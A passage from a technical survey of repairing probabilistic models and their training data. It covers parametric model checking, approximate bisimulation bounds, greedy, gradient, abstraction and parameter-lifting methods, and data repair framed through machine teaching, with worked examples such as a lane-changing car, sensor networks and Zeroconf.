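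The repair is the smallest in p and q, but it changes the car's behaviour a great deal. If the reading of the chain above is right, the probability of starting a lane change drops from 0.98 to about 0.26, and the probability of staying in lane at the first step rises from 0.02 to about 0.74. The cost p² + q² includes p² only once, although p affects three transitions. In the 2018 paper, Ghosh and colleagues equate the cost with the Frobenius norm of Z, which is calculated from the squares of all its entries. For the car, those squares would sum to 6p² + 4q², and minimising that sum would give p ≈ 0.354 and q ≈ 0.098.

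The factored formula also helps to explain why Ghosh and colleagues found no repair for the requirement that the car slow down with a probability below 0.1. If p and q cannot be negative, increasing either one can only raise the probability above 0.1817. According to the patent application, the problem becomes feasible when every transition has its own unknown. For example, raising the probability of completing a lane change to 0.95 in both directions would reduce the probability of slowing down to 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069.

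### How far a repair can change behaviour

Bartocci and colleagues state that the original and repaired chains are *ε-bisimilar*, where ε is the largest value in Z. Bisimilar states have the same labels and behave identically, while the behaviour of ε-bisimilar states may differ by up to ε. The previous section showed that the probability of a single path can change by more than ε, contrary to Ghosh and colleagues' reading of the bisimilarity claim. An event such as "the car slows down" usually covers many paths, so its probability can change by even more.

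The repair reported for the car shows how such changes accumulate. The figures for single steps and paths again depend on the interpretation of the chain given above.

| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: start moving left | 0.490 | 0.129 | −0.361 |
| Step: stay in lane at first | 0.020 | 0.742 | +0.722 |
| Path: start and complete a change to the left | 0.436 | 0.107 | −0.329 |
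| Path: start and complete a change to the right | 0.382 | 0.093 | −0.289 |
| Event: never slow down | 0.818 | 0.200 | −0.618 |

The probability of slowing down rises by 0.618, although the larger of the two parameters is only 0.361. Both lane-changing paths become less likely, each by less than 0.361, and the probability of the event that contains them falls by the sum. The car example therefore shows that an event's probability can change by more than the largest parameter. It doesn't show that the change can exceed the largest entry of Z, which is 2p, or about 0.722.

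A small change to a model's transition probabilities can cause a much larger change in the probability of an outcome. In the first section's example, a chain has a good exit and a bad exit, each with probability 0.001. Moving 0.0005 from the good exit to the bad one reduced the probability of the good outcome from one half to one quarter, which is 500 times the change in either transition.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) defines ε-bisimilarity so that ε limits how much the transition probabilities of paired states can differ. Paired states must have the same labels. If one state in a pair moves into a set T with probability x, the other must move into the states paired with members of T with probability at least x − ε. This must hold for every set T, in both directions.

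For a repair, it is natural to pair each state with its own copy in the repaired chain. Then ε must be at least as large as the change in the probability of moving to any *set* of next states, so the largest entry of Z may be too small. If the changes in one row are +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, no entry exceeds 0.1, but the probability of moving to one of the first two states rises by 0.2. Setting ε to the largest sum of positive entries in any row always works with this pairing. The car's first row has only one positive entry, so the sum of its positive entries is just its largest entry.

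Over several steps the possible difference grows. Bian and Abate prove that, for two ε-bisimilar states, the probability of any event that depends only on the labels seen during the first k steps differs by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

which is never more than kε. The reason is that two ε-bisimilar chains can be run side by side so that each step matches with probability at least 1 − ε. They then match for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the event can turn out differently only if a mismatch occurs.

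Bian and Abate also show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one state never reaches the target, while the other has a chance ε of reaching it at each step. Their probabilities of reaching the target within k steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In the example with two exits, ε is 0.0005. The bound for the first 100 steps is about 0.049, and the probability of the good outcome within those steps actually changes by about 0.045. But the bound approaches 1 as the number of steps increases, so it does not limit the change in the probability of an event without a time limit.

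A useful bound for such events must account for how long the chain runs. If the original chain takes T steps on average to settle into its final outcome, the probability of a mismatch before then is at most εT. The chain with two exits takes 500 steps on average, so the bound is 0.0005 × 500 = 0.25, which equals the actual change. For the car, εT is greater than 1, so the bound gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) examine the same question for ε-bisimilar states in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* and show that an earlier bound on the difference in the probability of eventually reaching a target is tight.

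Some papers define approximate bisimilarity more loosely, which leaves no useful limit on how much the probability of even a two-step event can differ between approximately bisimilar states. The looser definition compares only sets that contain every state paired with one of their members. Bian and Abate construct a row of states in which each state is paired with its neighbours and differs from them by at most ε, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. The whole row is the only set of these states that the definition compares, so two states that lead to opposite ends count as approximately bisimilar, even though one reaches the target within two steps with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. A repair avoids this problem if each state is paired only with its own copy.

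Spork and colleagues note that an arbitrarily small change in one probability can make two bisimilar states behave differently. Programs such as PARAM merge equivalent states to save work, but states that are equivalent in the learned chain may not be after the repair. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) identify pairs of states that stay equivalent whatever probabilities the existing transitions have. Such pairs can safely be merged before a repair, because the repair adds no transitions. Fatmi and colleagues also prove that a pair that stays equivalent under all sufficiently small changes to these probabilities stays equivalent under changes of any size.

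Even when ε is small, the other properties that matter need to be checked again. The car's repair happens to preserve the requirement that the car change lane or slow down with probability above 0.99, since it still does one or the other with probability 1. A designer can either add a constraint for each property to the optimisation or check the remaining properties after the repair.

### Repairing expected totals in a sensor network

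The same programme works for properties of expected rewards. The 2018 paper applies it to a wireless network of nine sensor nodes in a three-by-three grid, with one row close to the area being observed and another close to the base station. A message starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner, from which it can go directly to the base station. A node that receives the message may ignore it or try to forward it to a neighbour. Ghosh and colleagues model the network as an MDP and estimate its probabilities from records of earlier messages. They give each forwarding attempt a reward of 1, so the expected total reward is the average number of attempts per message.

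The two unknowns are corrections to the probability that a node ignores a message. The correction p applies to the rows nearest the observed area and the base station, and q applies to the other nodes. Ghosh and colleagues test three limits:

| Limit on expected attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | The learned model already satisfies it |
| 40 | Repair with p = −0.045 and q = −0.04 |
| 19 | The solver reports no feasible repair |

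Both corrections are negative, so the repaired nodes ignore fewer messages. A reduction of less than five percentage points is enough here, whereas the car needed a much larger change. The learned network needs more than 40 attempts on average, although the paper doesn't give the exact number.

The limit applies to the average, so an individual message may need many more attempts. An average of 40 guarantees only that at most one message in ten needs 400 or more. A designer who wants a limit for nearly every message would have to state it as a probability, for example by requiring that a message arrive within 100 attempts with probability at least 0.95.

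The repair probably fails at 19 because of the choice of unknowns, as it did for the car. It can make nodes ignore fewer messages, but it can't change the fixed probability that a node forwards one. Ghosh and colleagues don't support the result with a duality argument or an exhaustive search, so the only evidence for it is the solver's report. They then try data repair, which can also change the forwarding probability.

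For an MDP, the parametric model checker may return a different formula for each box of parameter values. The method in the patent application then solves a separate optimisation problem for each box and keeps the solution that changes the model least.

### Trading cost against reward in Zeroconf

Bartocci and colleagues define a *Max-Profit* version of model repair for cases where there is no obvious bound to meet and the designer wants to know how much change is worthwhile. It maximises e(v) − g(v), the expected reward minus the cost of the change, while requiring the repaired chain to satisfy φ.

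Their example is Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a network choose its own address. The device picks one of K addresses at random. If m devices are already on the network, the address is taken with probability q = m/K. The new device sends a query to check whether the address is in use. If it gets no answer, it repeats the query, up to n times, before keeping the address. Each query about an address in use goes unanswered with probability p, so the device can end up with an address that another device is using.

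Bartocci and colleagues fix n = 3 and p = 0.1 and allow only q to change, starting from 0.6. They want to shorten the procedure, so the profit decreases with both the expected number of steps and the cost of changing q. The best value they find is q = 0.5002, which reduces the expected number of steps from 6.15 to 5.1. With 60 devices on the network, this corresponds to increasing the number of addresses from 100 to about 120.

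A lower q would shorten the procedure further, since fewer devices would pick an address already in use, but the penalty for changing q would then outweigh the steps saved. The cost function sets how many saved steps justify a given change in q. Bartocci and colleagues do not report the cost function for this example, and a different one would give a different q.

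## Repairing larger Markov models

The car in the previous section has seven states and the die has thirteen. Bartocci and colleagues used a larger model to measure how the work of repair grows with the number of states. It models an attack in which an intruder tries to plant a false internet address on a server. The proposed fix has the server send each request from a randomly chosen port, so the intruder must guess the port number as well as the request's identification number. The repair has one unknown, the number of ports to choose from, and must keep the probability of a successful attack at or below 0.05. The number of requests the server makes determines the number of states.

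| Requests | States | Time for parametric model checking | Ports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.39 seconds | 5 |
| 5 | 1,237 | 15.8 seconds | 24 |
| 7 | 4,085 | 10 min 55 s | 33 |
| 10 | 14,992 | 528 min 33 s | 47 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of states grows by a factor of 12 and the time by a factor of about 2,000. The time therefore rises roughly with the cube of the number of states, as expected from Gaussian elimination. At that rate, a chain with 100,000 states would take more than three months on the same computer. The optimisation step took no longer for the larger models because it works only with the finished formula, which has a single unknown however many states the chain has.

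### What makes the problem hard

Besides the number of states, the size of the formula f(v) also makes repair difficult. The formula grows with its degree and with the number of unknowns. For a property without a time limit, the degree can be as high as the number of controllable states, because each of them can contribute one factor that contains an unknown. A polynomial of degree 10 can have up to 11 terms with one unknown, 3,003 with five and 184,756 with ten. State elimination also has to cancel common factors from these polynomials repeatedly, which is slow.

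*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the feasibility question for parametric Markov chains is *∃R-complete*, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several unknowns has a real root. Every known algorithm for that problem can take exponential time, so a faster program would not remove the difficulty entirely. The opposite question, whether all parameter values in a given range satisfy the property, is equally hard.

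This seems to contradict Bartocci and colleagues, who cite earlier work showing that finding suitable parameter values is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The two results must concern different classes of problem. In model repair, the chain is finite, the unknowns are real numbers and the transition probabilities are linear in them, so the problem reduces to polynomial inequalities, which are decidable. Wider classes of problem may be undecidable. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In *Model Repair Revamped*, Češka, Dehnert and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction between constructing probabilistic programs automatically, which is undecidable in general, and choosing a repair from a finite list, which is decidable.

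Much of the difficulty comes from unknowns that appear in more than one state. If each transition probability can vary independently within an interval, the model is an *interval Markov chain*, and checking it takes only polynomial time. Several of the methods below work best when states share few unknowns.

### Repairing one state at a time

Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, do without the formula and run an ordinary model checker repeatedly. If the probability of reaching an unsafe state must be at most λ, their algorithm works as follows:

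1. With the current parameter values, compute the probability of reaching the unsafe state from every state.
2. If the probability from the initial state is at most λ, stop.
3. Look for a state whose outgoing probabilities can shift towards safer successors without adding or removing a transition. If there is none, stop.
4. Make the change and return to step 1.

In one example, a robot tries to catch an object that moves at random between two places, and catching it at place 2 is dangerous. Before the repair, the robot also moves at random, so the probability of a dangerous catch is 1/2 whenever the two are apart. If the repair raises the robot's probability of staying at place 1 from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of a dangerous catch falls to 1/3 when the robot starts at place 1 and to 4/9 when it starts at place 2. For a start at place 1, Step 3 predicts a fall only to 0.4, because it uses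 the old probabilities of a dangerous catch from the successor states. The real improvement is larger because the robot may be at place 1 several times before it catches the object.

Pathak and colleagues prove that such a step never increases the probability from any state. They also state that when no further step is possible, the probability is as low as any permitted repair could make it. This is true if each state has its own unknowns, but it can fail if states share them. Suppose a chain moves from its first state to a second with probability x, then from the second to the unsafe state with probability 1 − x, and otherwise ends safely. The probability of failure is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 but 0.09 at x = 0.1. Lowering x makes the move to the second state less likely but the move from there to the unsafe state more likely, and raising x does the reverse. At x = 0.5 the algorithm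 finds no acceptable step and stops, even though this value gives the highest probability of failure.

The program starts its repairs near the end of the most probable path to the unsafe state, because changing a state further along the path could undo the benefit of a repair already made. For each state, it chooses the change that keeps the parameters closest to their original values. But it doesn't consider the size of that change when choosing which state to repair, so the complete repair may alter the parameters more than necessary.

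The table shows some of the larger experiments. The first three rows concern a robot that must avoid fatal cells on a square grid. The last row concerns Crowds, a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it between randomly chosen members.

| Model | States | Time | Probability before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 65,537 | 193 s | 0.130 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
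| Grid | 262,145 | 167 s | 0.168 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Grid | 1,048,577 | 407 s | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Crowds | 6,534,529 | 689 s | 0.589 | 0.332 | 0.323 |

Model checking took most of the time on the grids. The second and third runs reached the 45-minute time limit when the program checked the model after every repair, but finished when it made 20 and 100 repairs, respectively, between checks.

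The two largest models in the table still violate their properties after the repair. Pathak and colleagues nevertheless count the Crowds experiments as successful. They had deliberately lowered the probability of forwarding a message from 0.8 to 0.1, and in the run shown here the repair raised it to 0.82, close to the original setting. In all six Crowds experiments, however, the final probability is slightly above the target. The method can process models with millions of states, but the largest model it brought within the required bound has about 262,000.

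### Following the gradient

Greedy repair depends only on whether a change to a state helps. *Gradient descent* also uses the size of the effect and changes all the unknowns at once, each in proportion to its influence on the result.

Let x be the list of success probabilities from the states where the chain is still running, A the matrix of transitions between those states, and b the list of probabilities of succeeding at the next step. Then x = Ax + b. Differentiating both sides with respect to one unknown and solving for ∂x gives

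∂x = (I − A)⁻¹((∂A)x + ∂b),

where I is the identity matrix. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, credit this method to a 2022 paper by Heck and others. A program first solves the equations for x with the current numbers, and then solves a second system with the same matrix for each unknown. It never has to handle a polynomial in many unknowns.

The message sender from the first section succeeds with probability 0.98 and tries again with probability 0.01, so A = 0.01, b = 0.98 and x is about 0.9899. If the repair moves probability v from failing to succeeding, then ∂A = 0 and ∂b = 1, so ∂x = 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The required probability of 0.99 is about 0.0001 higher than x, so v has to be about 0.0001, the same repair as before. If v comes from retrying instead, then ∂A = −1 and ∂b = 1, so ∂x is only about 0.0102. This is about a hundredth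 of the effect, which explains why that repair would have reduced the probability of retrying to zero.

Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, and a repair that reaches the bound may not have the lowest cost. Searching for a low-cost repair requires an objective that includes the cost as well as the probability. But gradient descent can handle many more unknowns than an exact search. According to Gall and colleagues, exact tools rarely handle more than a few dozen.

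The method still has to store the whole transition matrix, which may not fit in memory. A program could save work by following the equations for only a fixed number of steps, but this ignores whatever happens later and so biases the gradient. Gall and colleagues estimate the gradient from simulated runs instead:

1. Simulate the chain with the current parameter values until it ends.
2. For each transition taken, divide the derivative of its probability by the probability itself, and add up the results.
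3. Multiply the sum by the reward for the run, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure when the aim is to estimate a success probability.
4. Repeat, and take the average over all the runs.

The division in step 2 gives the derivative of the logarithm of the probability. The probability of a path is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each transition. For the message sender, with v moved from failing to succeeding, every successful run ends with a transition of probability 0.98 + v, which contributes 1/0.98 at v = 0. Failed runs contribute nothing, so the average is (98/99)/0.98 = 1/0.99, as above.

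Gall and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the chain ends with probability 1 and its probabilities meet some mild conditions. One condition is that any transition with probability zero must also have a derivative of zero. Graph-preserving parameter values, which keep every transition, satisfy this condition. The program only needs to calculate the probabilities of the transitions it simulates, so it never builds the state space. The method also works for models with a continuous range of states.

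Individual estimates vary, however, most of all for rare events. If only one run in 100,000 fails, almost every run contributes nothing to an estimate of how the failure probability changes. Gall and colleagues report that in their experiments the method handled models orders of magnitude larger than linear solvers could, and that it improved rewards faster within a fixed time limit.

### Repairing a smaller version of the model

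Another approach merges states before the repair. Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros (2018), in *Abstract Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, replace a large chain with an abstract one whose states stand for groups of original states. States in the same group may have different transition probabilities, so the abstract chain gives only lower and upper limits on the probability of each move between groups. A model checker then returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for the abstract chain, and a "true" or "false" result also holds for the original chain.

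For a property that requires the probability of reaching a target to be at least p, the method has these steps:

1. Put the target states in one group and all the others in another.
2. Find the smallest number v₀ that, when added to the lower limits along the shortest paths to the target, makes the abstract chain satisfy the property.
3. Spread this change over the corresponding transitions of the original chain.
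4. Build the abstract version of the changed chain and check it. If it satisfies the property, stop.
5. If step 2, 3 or 4 fails, split the groups and try again.

In one example, a robot moves among 16 coloured cells and has to reach the green one with probability at least 0.325. Dividing the cells into two groups is too coarse for a repair. With three groups, the lower limits give x₀ = v₀x₁ and x₁ = (2/3)x₁ + v₀, so x₀ = 3v₀² and v₀ must be at least about 0.329. The optimisation problem has three equations instead of sixteen.

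The repaired chain is usually further from the original than necessary, because one number determines the change to many transitions. Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes in all transition probabilities, and compare their method with the same algorithm applied directly to the original chain. For an extended version of the dice game craps with 3,843 states, direct repair took eight and a half hours and changed the chain by 230.6. Repair with six groups took 0.1 seconds and changed it by 322.9.

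With 7,683 states, direct repair did not finish in 14 hours. The abstract repair still took 0.1 seconds, and further splitting reduced the distance at the cost of more time:

| Number of groups | Total time | Distance from the original chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 seconds | 645.4 |
| 123 | 1.2 seconds | 608.5 |
| 483 | 19.1 seconds | 562.4 |
| 3,843 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 488.7 |

The size of the abstract repair relative to the direct one depends heavily on the model. In a protocol that authenticates users before they send messages, the two repairs were the same size. For Zeroconf with 3,203 states, the abstract repair was about 46 times as large. The method saves the least time on the gambler's ruin, in which a player wins or loses one coin at a time. Its states form a long line, and the method found a repair only after splitting them into about half as many groups as there are states.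 For 3,521 states this took 45 minutes, compared with eight hours for direct repair.

### Deciding whole ranges of parameter values

The methods so far look for a single repair. They can miss a repair that exists, or find one that changes the model more than necessary. To rule this out, a method has to cover the whole range of permitted values.

In *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Hahn and colleagues do this for MDPs, where the formula can change whenever a different policy becomes best. They divide the permitted values into rectangles and use a constraint solver to decide whether the property holds throughout each one or fails throughout it. They split any rectangle the solver cannot decide, and stop when the undecided rectangles cover less than a chosen share of the range. The lowest cost at a corner of a satisfying rectangle is an upper bound on the cost of the best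 repair, and the undecided rectangles provide a lower bound.

The case study is a computer virus that spreads through nine machines, with the middle row acting as a barrier between the other two. The expected number of attacks before the virus reaches the opposite corner must be at least 20, even for the worst-case choice of targets, but it is 16 in the original model. The two unknowns are the increases in the probability that barrier machines and other machines detect the virus, both initially 0.5. The method's repair raises each probability by about 0.1, with a cost of 0.0204. This took two minutes for a model with 809 states and left 5 per cent of the range of the unknowns undecided.

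Chen and colleagues also try three random search methods, which test individual parameter values with the model checker and add a large penalty to the cost if the property fails. All three finished within 20 seconds. The best was particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of trial points moves towards the best values found so far. It took four to seven seconds when searching for the lowest cost. In its best runs it found a repair with a cost of 0.0200, slightly lower than the one from the rectangles. But random search gives no lower bound on the cost, so on its own it could not show how close this repair is to the best possible one.

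For Markov chains with more states and parameters, the leading method of this kind is *parameter lifting*. It replaces each parametric probability with the interval of values it can take in a region of the parameter space, and lets the probabilities at different states vary independently. The result is an interval Markov chain, which is much easier to check. If even its highest probability is below the bound, the property holds for every parameter value in the region. If not, the method splits the region and tries again.

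Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which the probability of reaching the target is p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, so a bound of 0.2 holds. But the interval chain can use p = 0.6 in one state and p = 0.3 in another, so its maximum is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. Restricting p to between 0.3 and 0.4 lowers this maximum to 0.196, which is below the bound, but the rest of the range needs further splitting. The proof requires at least six interval chains.

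Heck and colleagues' generalised version first merges steps that depend on the same parameter. In the example, p and 1 − p become the single probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25. The highest probability is then 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, and one check is enough. Standard parameter lifting cannot do this because it requires expressions that only rise or only fall, and p(1 − p) rises and then falls. The generalised method also accepts regions in which some transitions disappear, and parameters that take only whole-number values. With merging, it took seconds to analyse some benchmarks with up to 100 parameters that the standard method could not handle.

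Parameter lifting can support a search for the lowest-cost repair, though it does not perform the search itself. If it proves that the property holds throughout a small region around a proposed repair, the repair's values can be rounded within that region without violating the property. If it proves that every value in a region violates the property, the region contains no repair. When that region includes every change below a certain cost, every repair must have at least that cost.

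### Choosing from a finite list of designs

All the methods above except generalised parameter lifting keep the original transitions. Buccafurri and colleagues let a repair add or remove transitions in models without probabilities, and Češka and colleagues do the same for probabilistic models. In their method, the designer leaves gaps in the model and lists the options for each gap. Each combination of options is one design, so the number of designs is finite but grows exponentially with the number of gaps.

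One of their two methods starts by analysing all the designs at once. It builds an MDP whose actions correspond to the different options, and simplifies it so that a policy may switch between designs along the way. This can only widen the range of possible probabilities. If the lowest probability is above an upper bound, no design works, and if the highest is within the bound, they all do. Otherwise the method splits the designs into two groups and repeats the check on each.

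The other method tests one design at a time and uses each failure to eliminate others. Suppose the probability of reaching state 2 must be at most 2/5, and a design moves to state 2 at the first step with probability 1/2. That transition alone violates the property, so every design that includes it must fail, and the method eliminates them all without building them.

Češka and colleagues test this approach on a power manager that decides when a device should sleep or wake up. The power manager has more than 300,000 possible designs, which average over 5,000 states each. They showed in 20 minutes that no design meets three requirements at once, while testing every design took more than 20 hours. In a second experiment, with more than a million strategies for a robot in a maze, they took seconds to find the four within 2 per cent of the best, while testing them all took several hours.

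In both methods, a probability can take only the values on the list, so it can't be adjusted continuously. The first method has difficulty with rules about which options may be combined. The second slows down considerably when the bound is close to the actual probability.

### Approximating the formula

In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the exact formula with a simpler polynomial and optimise that instead. They draw parameter values at random, run the model checker for each, and solve a linear programme to fit a polynomial to the results. For an MDP, each sample uses the best policy for those values, so a single polynomial can cover regions where different policies are best. The linear programme also returns an error margin λ.

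The guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). With a chosen level of confidence, the polynomial is within λ of the true value for all but a small fraction ε of the parameter range. This exception matters for repair because an optimiser searches for unusually good values and may find one where the polynomial is wrong. Even where the error is within λ, a polynomial value of 0.045 would not establish a bound of 0.05 if λ were 0.01, because the true value could be as high as 0.055.

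Chi and colleagues search for the best parameter values with DIRECT, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter range into smaller rectangles. It concentrates on promising areas while still exploring the others, and it needs no derivatives. If we know a limit on how fast the true function can change, the size of the rectangles bounds how far the result can be from the optimum. In the PAC version, the approximation error adds to this bound.

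On 2,997 benchmarks, DIRECT solved fewer problems than the optimiser Chi and colleagues had used before. On the problems both solved, DIRECT was usually faster and often found slightly better values, though most differences were smaller than the error margin.

### Which repairs need a final check

A model checker can test a repaired model without parametric methods if the model fits in memory. Confirming a proposed repair is therefore much easier than finding one or proving that no smaller repair exists.

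| Method | Does the result already satisfy φ? | What it shows about other repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy local repair | Yes, if the last check met the bound | If it stops early, no repair exists, provided that states share no unknowns |
| Gradient descent | Only after a separate check | Nothing |
| Sampled gradients | Only after a separate check | Nothing |
| Repair on an abstraction | Yes, through the check of the abstract chain | Nothing about the lowest cost |
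| Rectangles for MDPs | Yes, if a constraint solver decided the rectangle | Upper and lower bounds on the lowest cost |
| Random search for MDPs | Yes, if the model checker accepted the point | An upper bound on the lowest cost |
| Parameter lifting | Yes, for every value in a proven region | Can prove that a region contains no repair |
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | Yes | Can prove that no design on the list works |
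| PAC approximation | Only after a separate check | Statistical information about most of the range |

PRISM's parametric mode only samples points in each box, so the entry for rectangles does not cover it, and a repair found in this mode still needs an ordinary check.

When a repair uses sampled gradients, an exact final check may be impossible, because a model that is too large for a linear solver is often too large for a model checker as well. The alternative is to simulate the repaired model many times and count how often it violates the property. By a standard bound, about 26,500 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. That estimate is too coarse to confirm that the probability of failure is below a limit of 0.0001, and the same method would need more than 100 million runs to get within even 0.0001.

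## Data repair: changing the training data so that the relearned model satisfies the property

Unlike the methods in the last three sections, data repair leaves the parameters to the learning algorithm and changes only the records it learns from. Ghosh and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

- minimise E(D, D′)
- subject to M(Θ*) ⊨ φ
- where Θ* minimises R(D′, Θ) + λΩ(Θ).

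The last line is the inner problem, which is ordinary training. R measures how badly a model with parameters Θ fits the data, Ω penalises extreme parameters, and λ is the weight of that penalty. The first two lines are the outer problem, which is the first section's definition of data repair, with the effort of changing the data now written as E.

Trying every subset of the training records is impractical. With 1,000 records there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and each needs its own training run and a check against the property.

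### Machine teaching

Two-level problems of this kind come from *machine teaching*, which Zhu's *Machine Teaching* (2015) defines as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. The teacher knows the target but can influence the learner only through examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) points out that the teacher must know the learning algorithm to state the problem. Data repair also requires this knowledge, because a data set repaired for maximum likelihood may not give a model that satisfies φ if someone later trains on it with another method.

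Ghosh and colleagues take their formulation from Mei and Zhu (2015), *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, where the teacher is an attacker who changes the training data so that the learner produces the model they want. The attacker keeps the changes small to avoid detection. Mei and Zhu minimise the sum of the attacker's effort and a *risk* that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Data repair keeps the effort term and replaces the risk term with the condition that the model satisfies φ.

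One example of an attack on training data has the same form as data repair. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted by least squares falls by 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. The attacker wants to hide this trend, so they require that the slope not be negative after the line is refitted to the changed data.

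Let t be the year minus 1950. Adding δₜ days to the count for year t raises the slope by the sum of all the products tδₜ, divided by 85,850 (the sum of the squares of t). A rise of 0.1 can come about in very different ways:

- If the effort is the sum of the squared changes, the cheapest attack sets δₜ = 0.1t. Every count except the middle one changes, by at most five days.
- If the effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the cheapest attack changes only the count for 2000, because a year at the end of the range has the most leverage. That count has to rise by about 172 days.

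Both attacks produce a flat line. An analyst looking through the data would notice the second immediately but probably miss the first.

### Why the problem is solvable for Markov models

For a Markov chain, training has an exact formula. Give each trace a weight w between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the trace stays in the data and 0 means that it is dropped. Maximum likelihood then counts transitions as before, but multiplies each count by the weight of its trace:

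p̂ᵢⱼ(w) = Σₜ wₜ nᵢⱼ(t) / Σₜ wₜ nᵢ(t).

Here nᵢⱼ(t) is the number of times state j follows state i in trace t, and nᵢ(t) is the number of departures from i in t. Each transition probability is a ratio of two polynomials in the weights. State elimination keeps this form, so the probability of the property is also a rational function of the weights. The repair problem therefore no longer contains an inner problem and is a nonlinear programme like the one for model repair. For an MDP there may again be several such programmes, one for each region of the parameters.

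The message sender from the first section shows the steps. Its log has 980 successes, 10 failures and 10 retries, and the message must get through before any failure with a probability of at least 0.99. If the repair keeps a share k of the failures, the learned probability is

980/(980 + 10k),

which reaches 0.99 when k is at most 98/99. The cheapest repair therefore removes about a tenth of one failure record. Fractions like this come from letting the weights vary continuously, which avoids the search through all subsets. They are harmless if the learner accepts weighted records. If it doesn't, the engineer has to round, in this case by deleting one whole record, and then check the new model again.

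A separate weight for each record would give the parametric model checker 1,000 unknowns, far more than it can handle. Grouping records with the same transitions solves this problem. These records have the same effect on the chain, so they can share a weight without any loss of accuracy. But the solution then gives only the number of records to drop from each group, so it can't identify the corrupt record among ten identical failure records.

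### Which traces the repair drops

The choice of effort function matters as much here as for the lake. In the 2016 paper, Ghosh and colleagues use the sum of the squares of the shares dropped. In the 2018 paper, they use the number of records minus the sum of the squares of the shares *kept*. Both equal the number of records dropped when every record is either fully kept or fully dropped, but they differ when records are partly dropped. Dropping half of each of two records has an effort of 0.5 under the earlier function and 1.5 under the later one, while dropping one record completely has an effort of 1 under both. Minimizing the earlier function therefore spreads the change over many records, while minimizing the later one concentrates it.

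The lane-changing car makes the difference visible. Model repair with two unknowns could not make its probability of slowing down less than 0.1. Data repair could, but the 2016 paper doesn't report which traces it dropped. The patent application by Ghosh and colleagues lists eight kinds of trace with a weight for each, which is enough for a calculation. (It prints one weight as 98, but the other figures fit only if this is 9.8.)

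The car completes a lane change in two kinds of trace, which have a total weight of 163.66. In the other six, which have a total weight of 34.34, it eventually slows down. The probability of slowing down in this chain is the weighted share of those six kinds, about 0.173, which is close to the case study's 0.182. To bring it down to 0.1, the repair has to remove a weight of about 16.2 from the traces that lead to slowing down, nearly half of their total. The table gives the repair that takes the least effort under each effort function, with one unknown for each kind of trace.

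| Kind of trace | Weight | Dropped, 2016 effort | Dropped, 2018 effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts moving right, then slows down | 19.6 | 65% | 82% |
| Starts moving left, then slows down | 9.8 | 32% | 0 |
| Starts moving right, then stays in lane | 1.96 | 6% | 0 |
| Stays in lane, then slows down | 1.8 | 6% | 0 |
| Starts moving left, then stays in lane | 0.98 | 3% | 0 |
| Stays in lane at the same speed | 0.2 | 1% | 0 |

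If the effort were the total weight dropped, these solutions and many others would all require the same effort. The property determines only how much evidence of slowing down must be removed, so the effort function determines which traces it is removed from. Neither effort function uses any information about whether a trace is genuine.

### The sensor network

The 2018 paper applies data repair to the sensor network under the limit that model repair could not meet, an average of at most 19 forwarding attempts. The message goes through in 40 per cent of the forwarding traces. Ghosh and colleagues also use traces of ignored messages from two nodes, the messages' destination and one near their source, each of which ignores half its messages.

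Reweighting the traces gives three new probabilities:

- forwarding: 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6p)
- ignoring, at the destination node: 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q)
- ignoring, at the node near the source: 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5r).

In the first formula, p is the ratio p₂/p₁, where p₁ applies to successful forwards and p₂ to failed ones. The paper calls p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of dropping a trace, but the formula is correct only if they are the shares of traces kept. If they were dropping probabilities, the remaining successes and failures would be 0.4(1 − p₁) and 0.6(1 − p₂), and the result would depend on more than p₂/p₁. The solution would also make no sense, because the repair would mostly discard successful forwards, which could not reduce the number of attempts.

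The solver returns p = 0.00001, q = 18.8129 and r = 18.813. If all the favourable traces stay in the data, this means the following:

| Probability | Before | After | Unfavourable traces discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forward succeeds | 0.4 | 0.99999 | 99.999% of failed forwards |
| The destination node ignores a message | 0.5 | 0.050 | 94.7% of ignored messages |
| The node near the source ignores a message | 0.5 | 0.050 | 94.7% of ignored messages |

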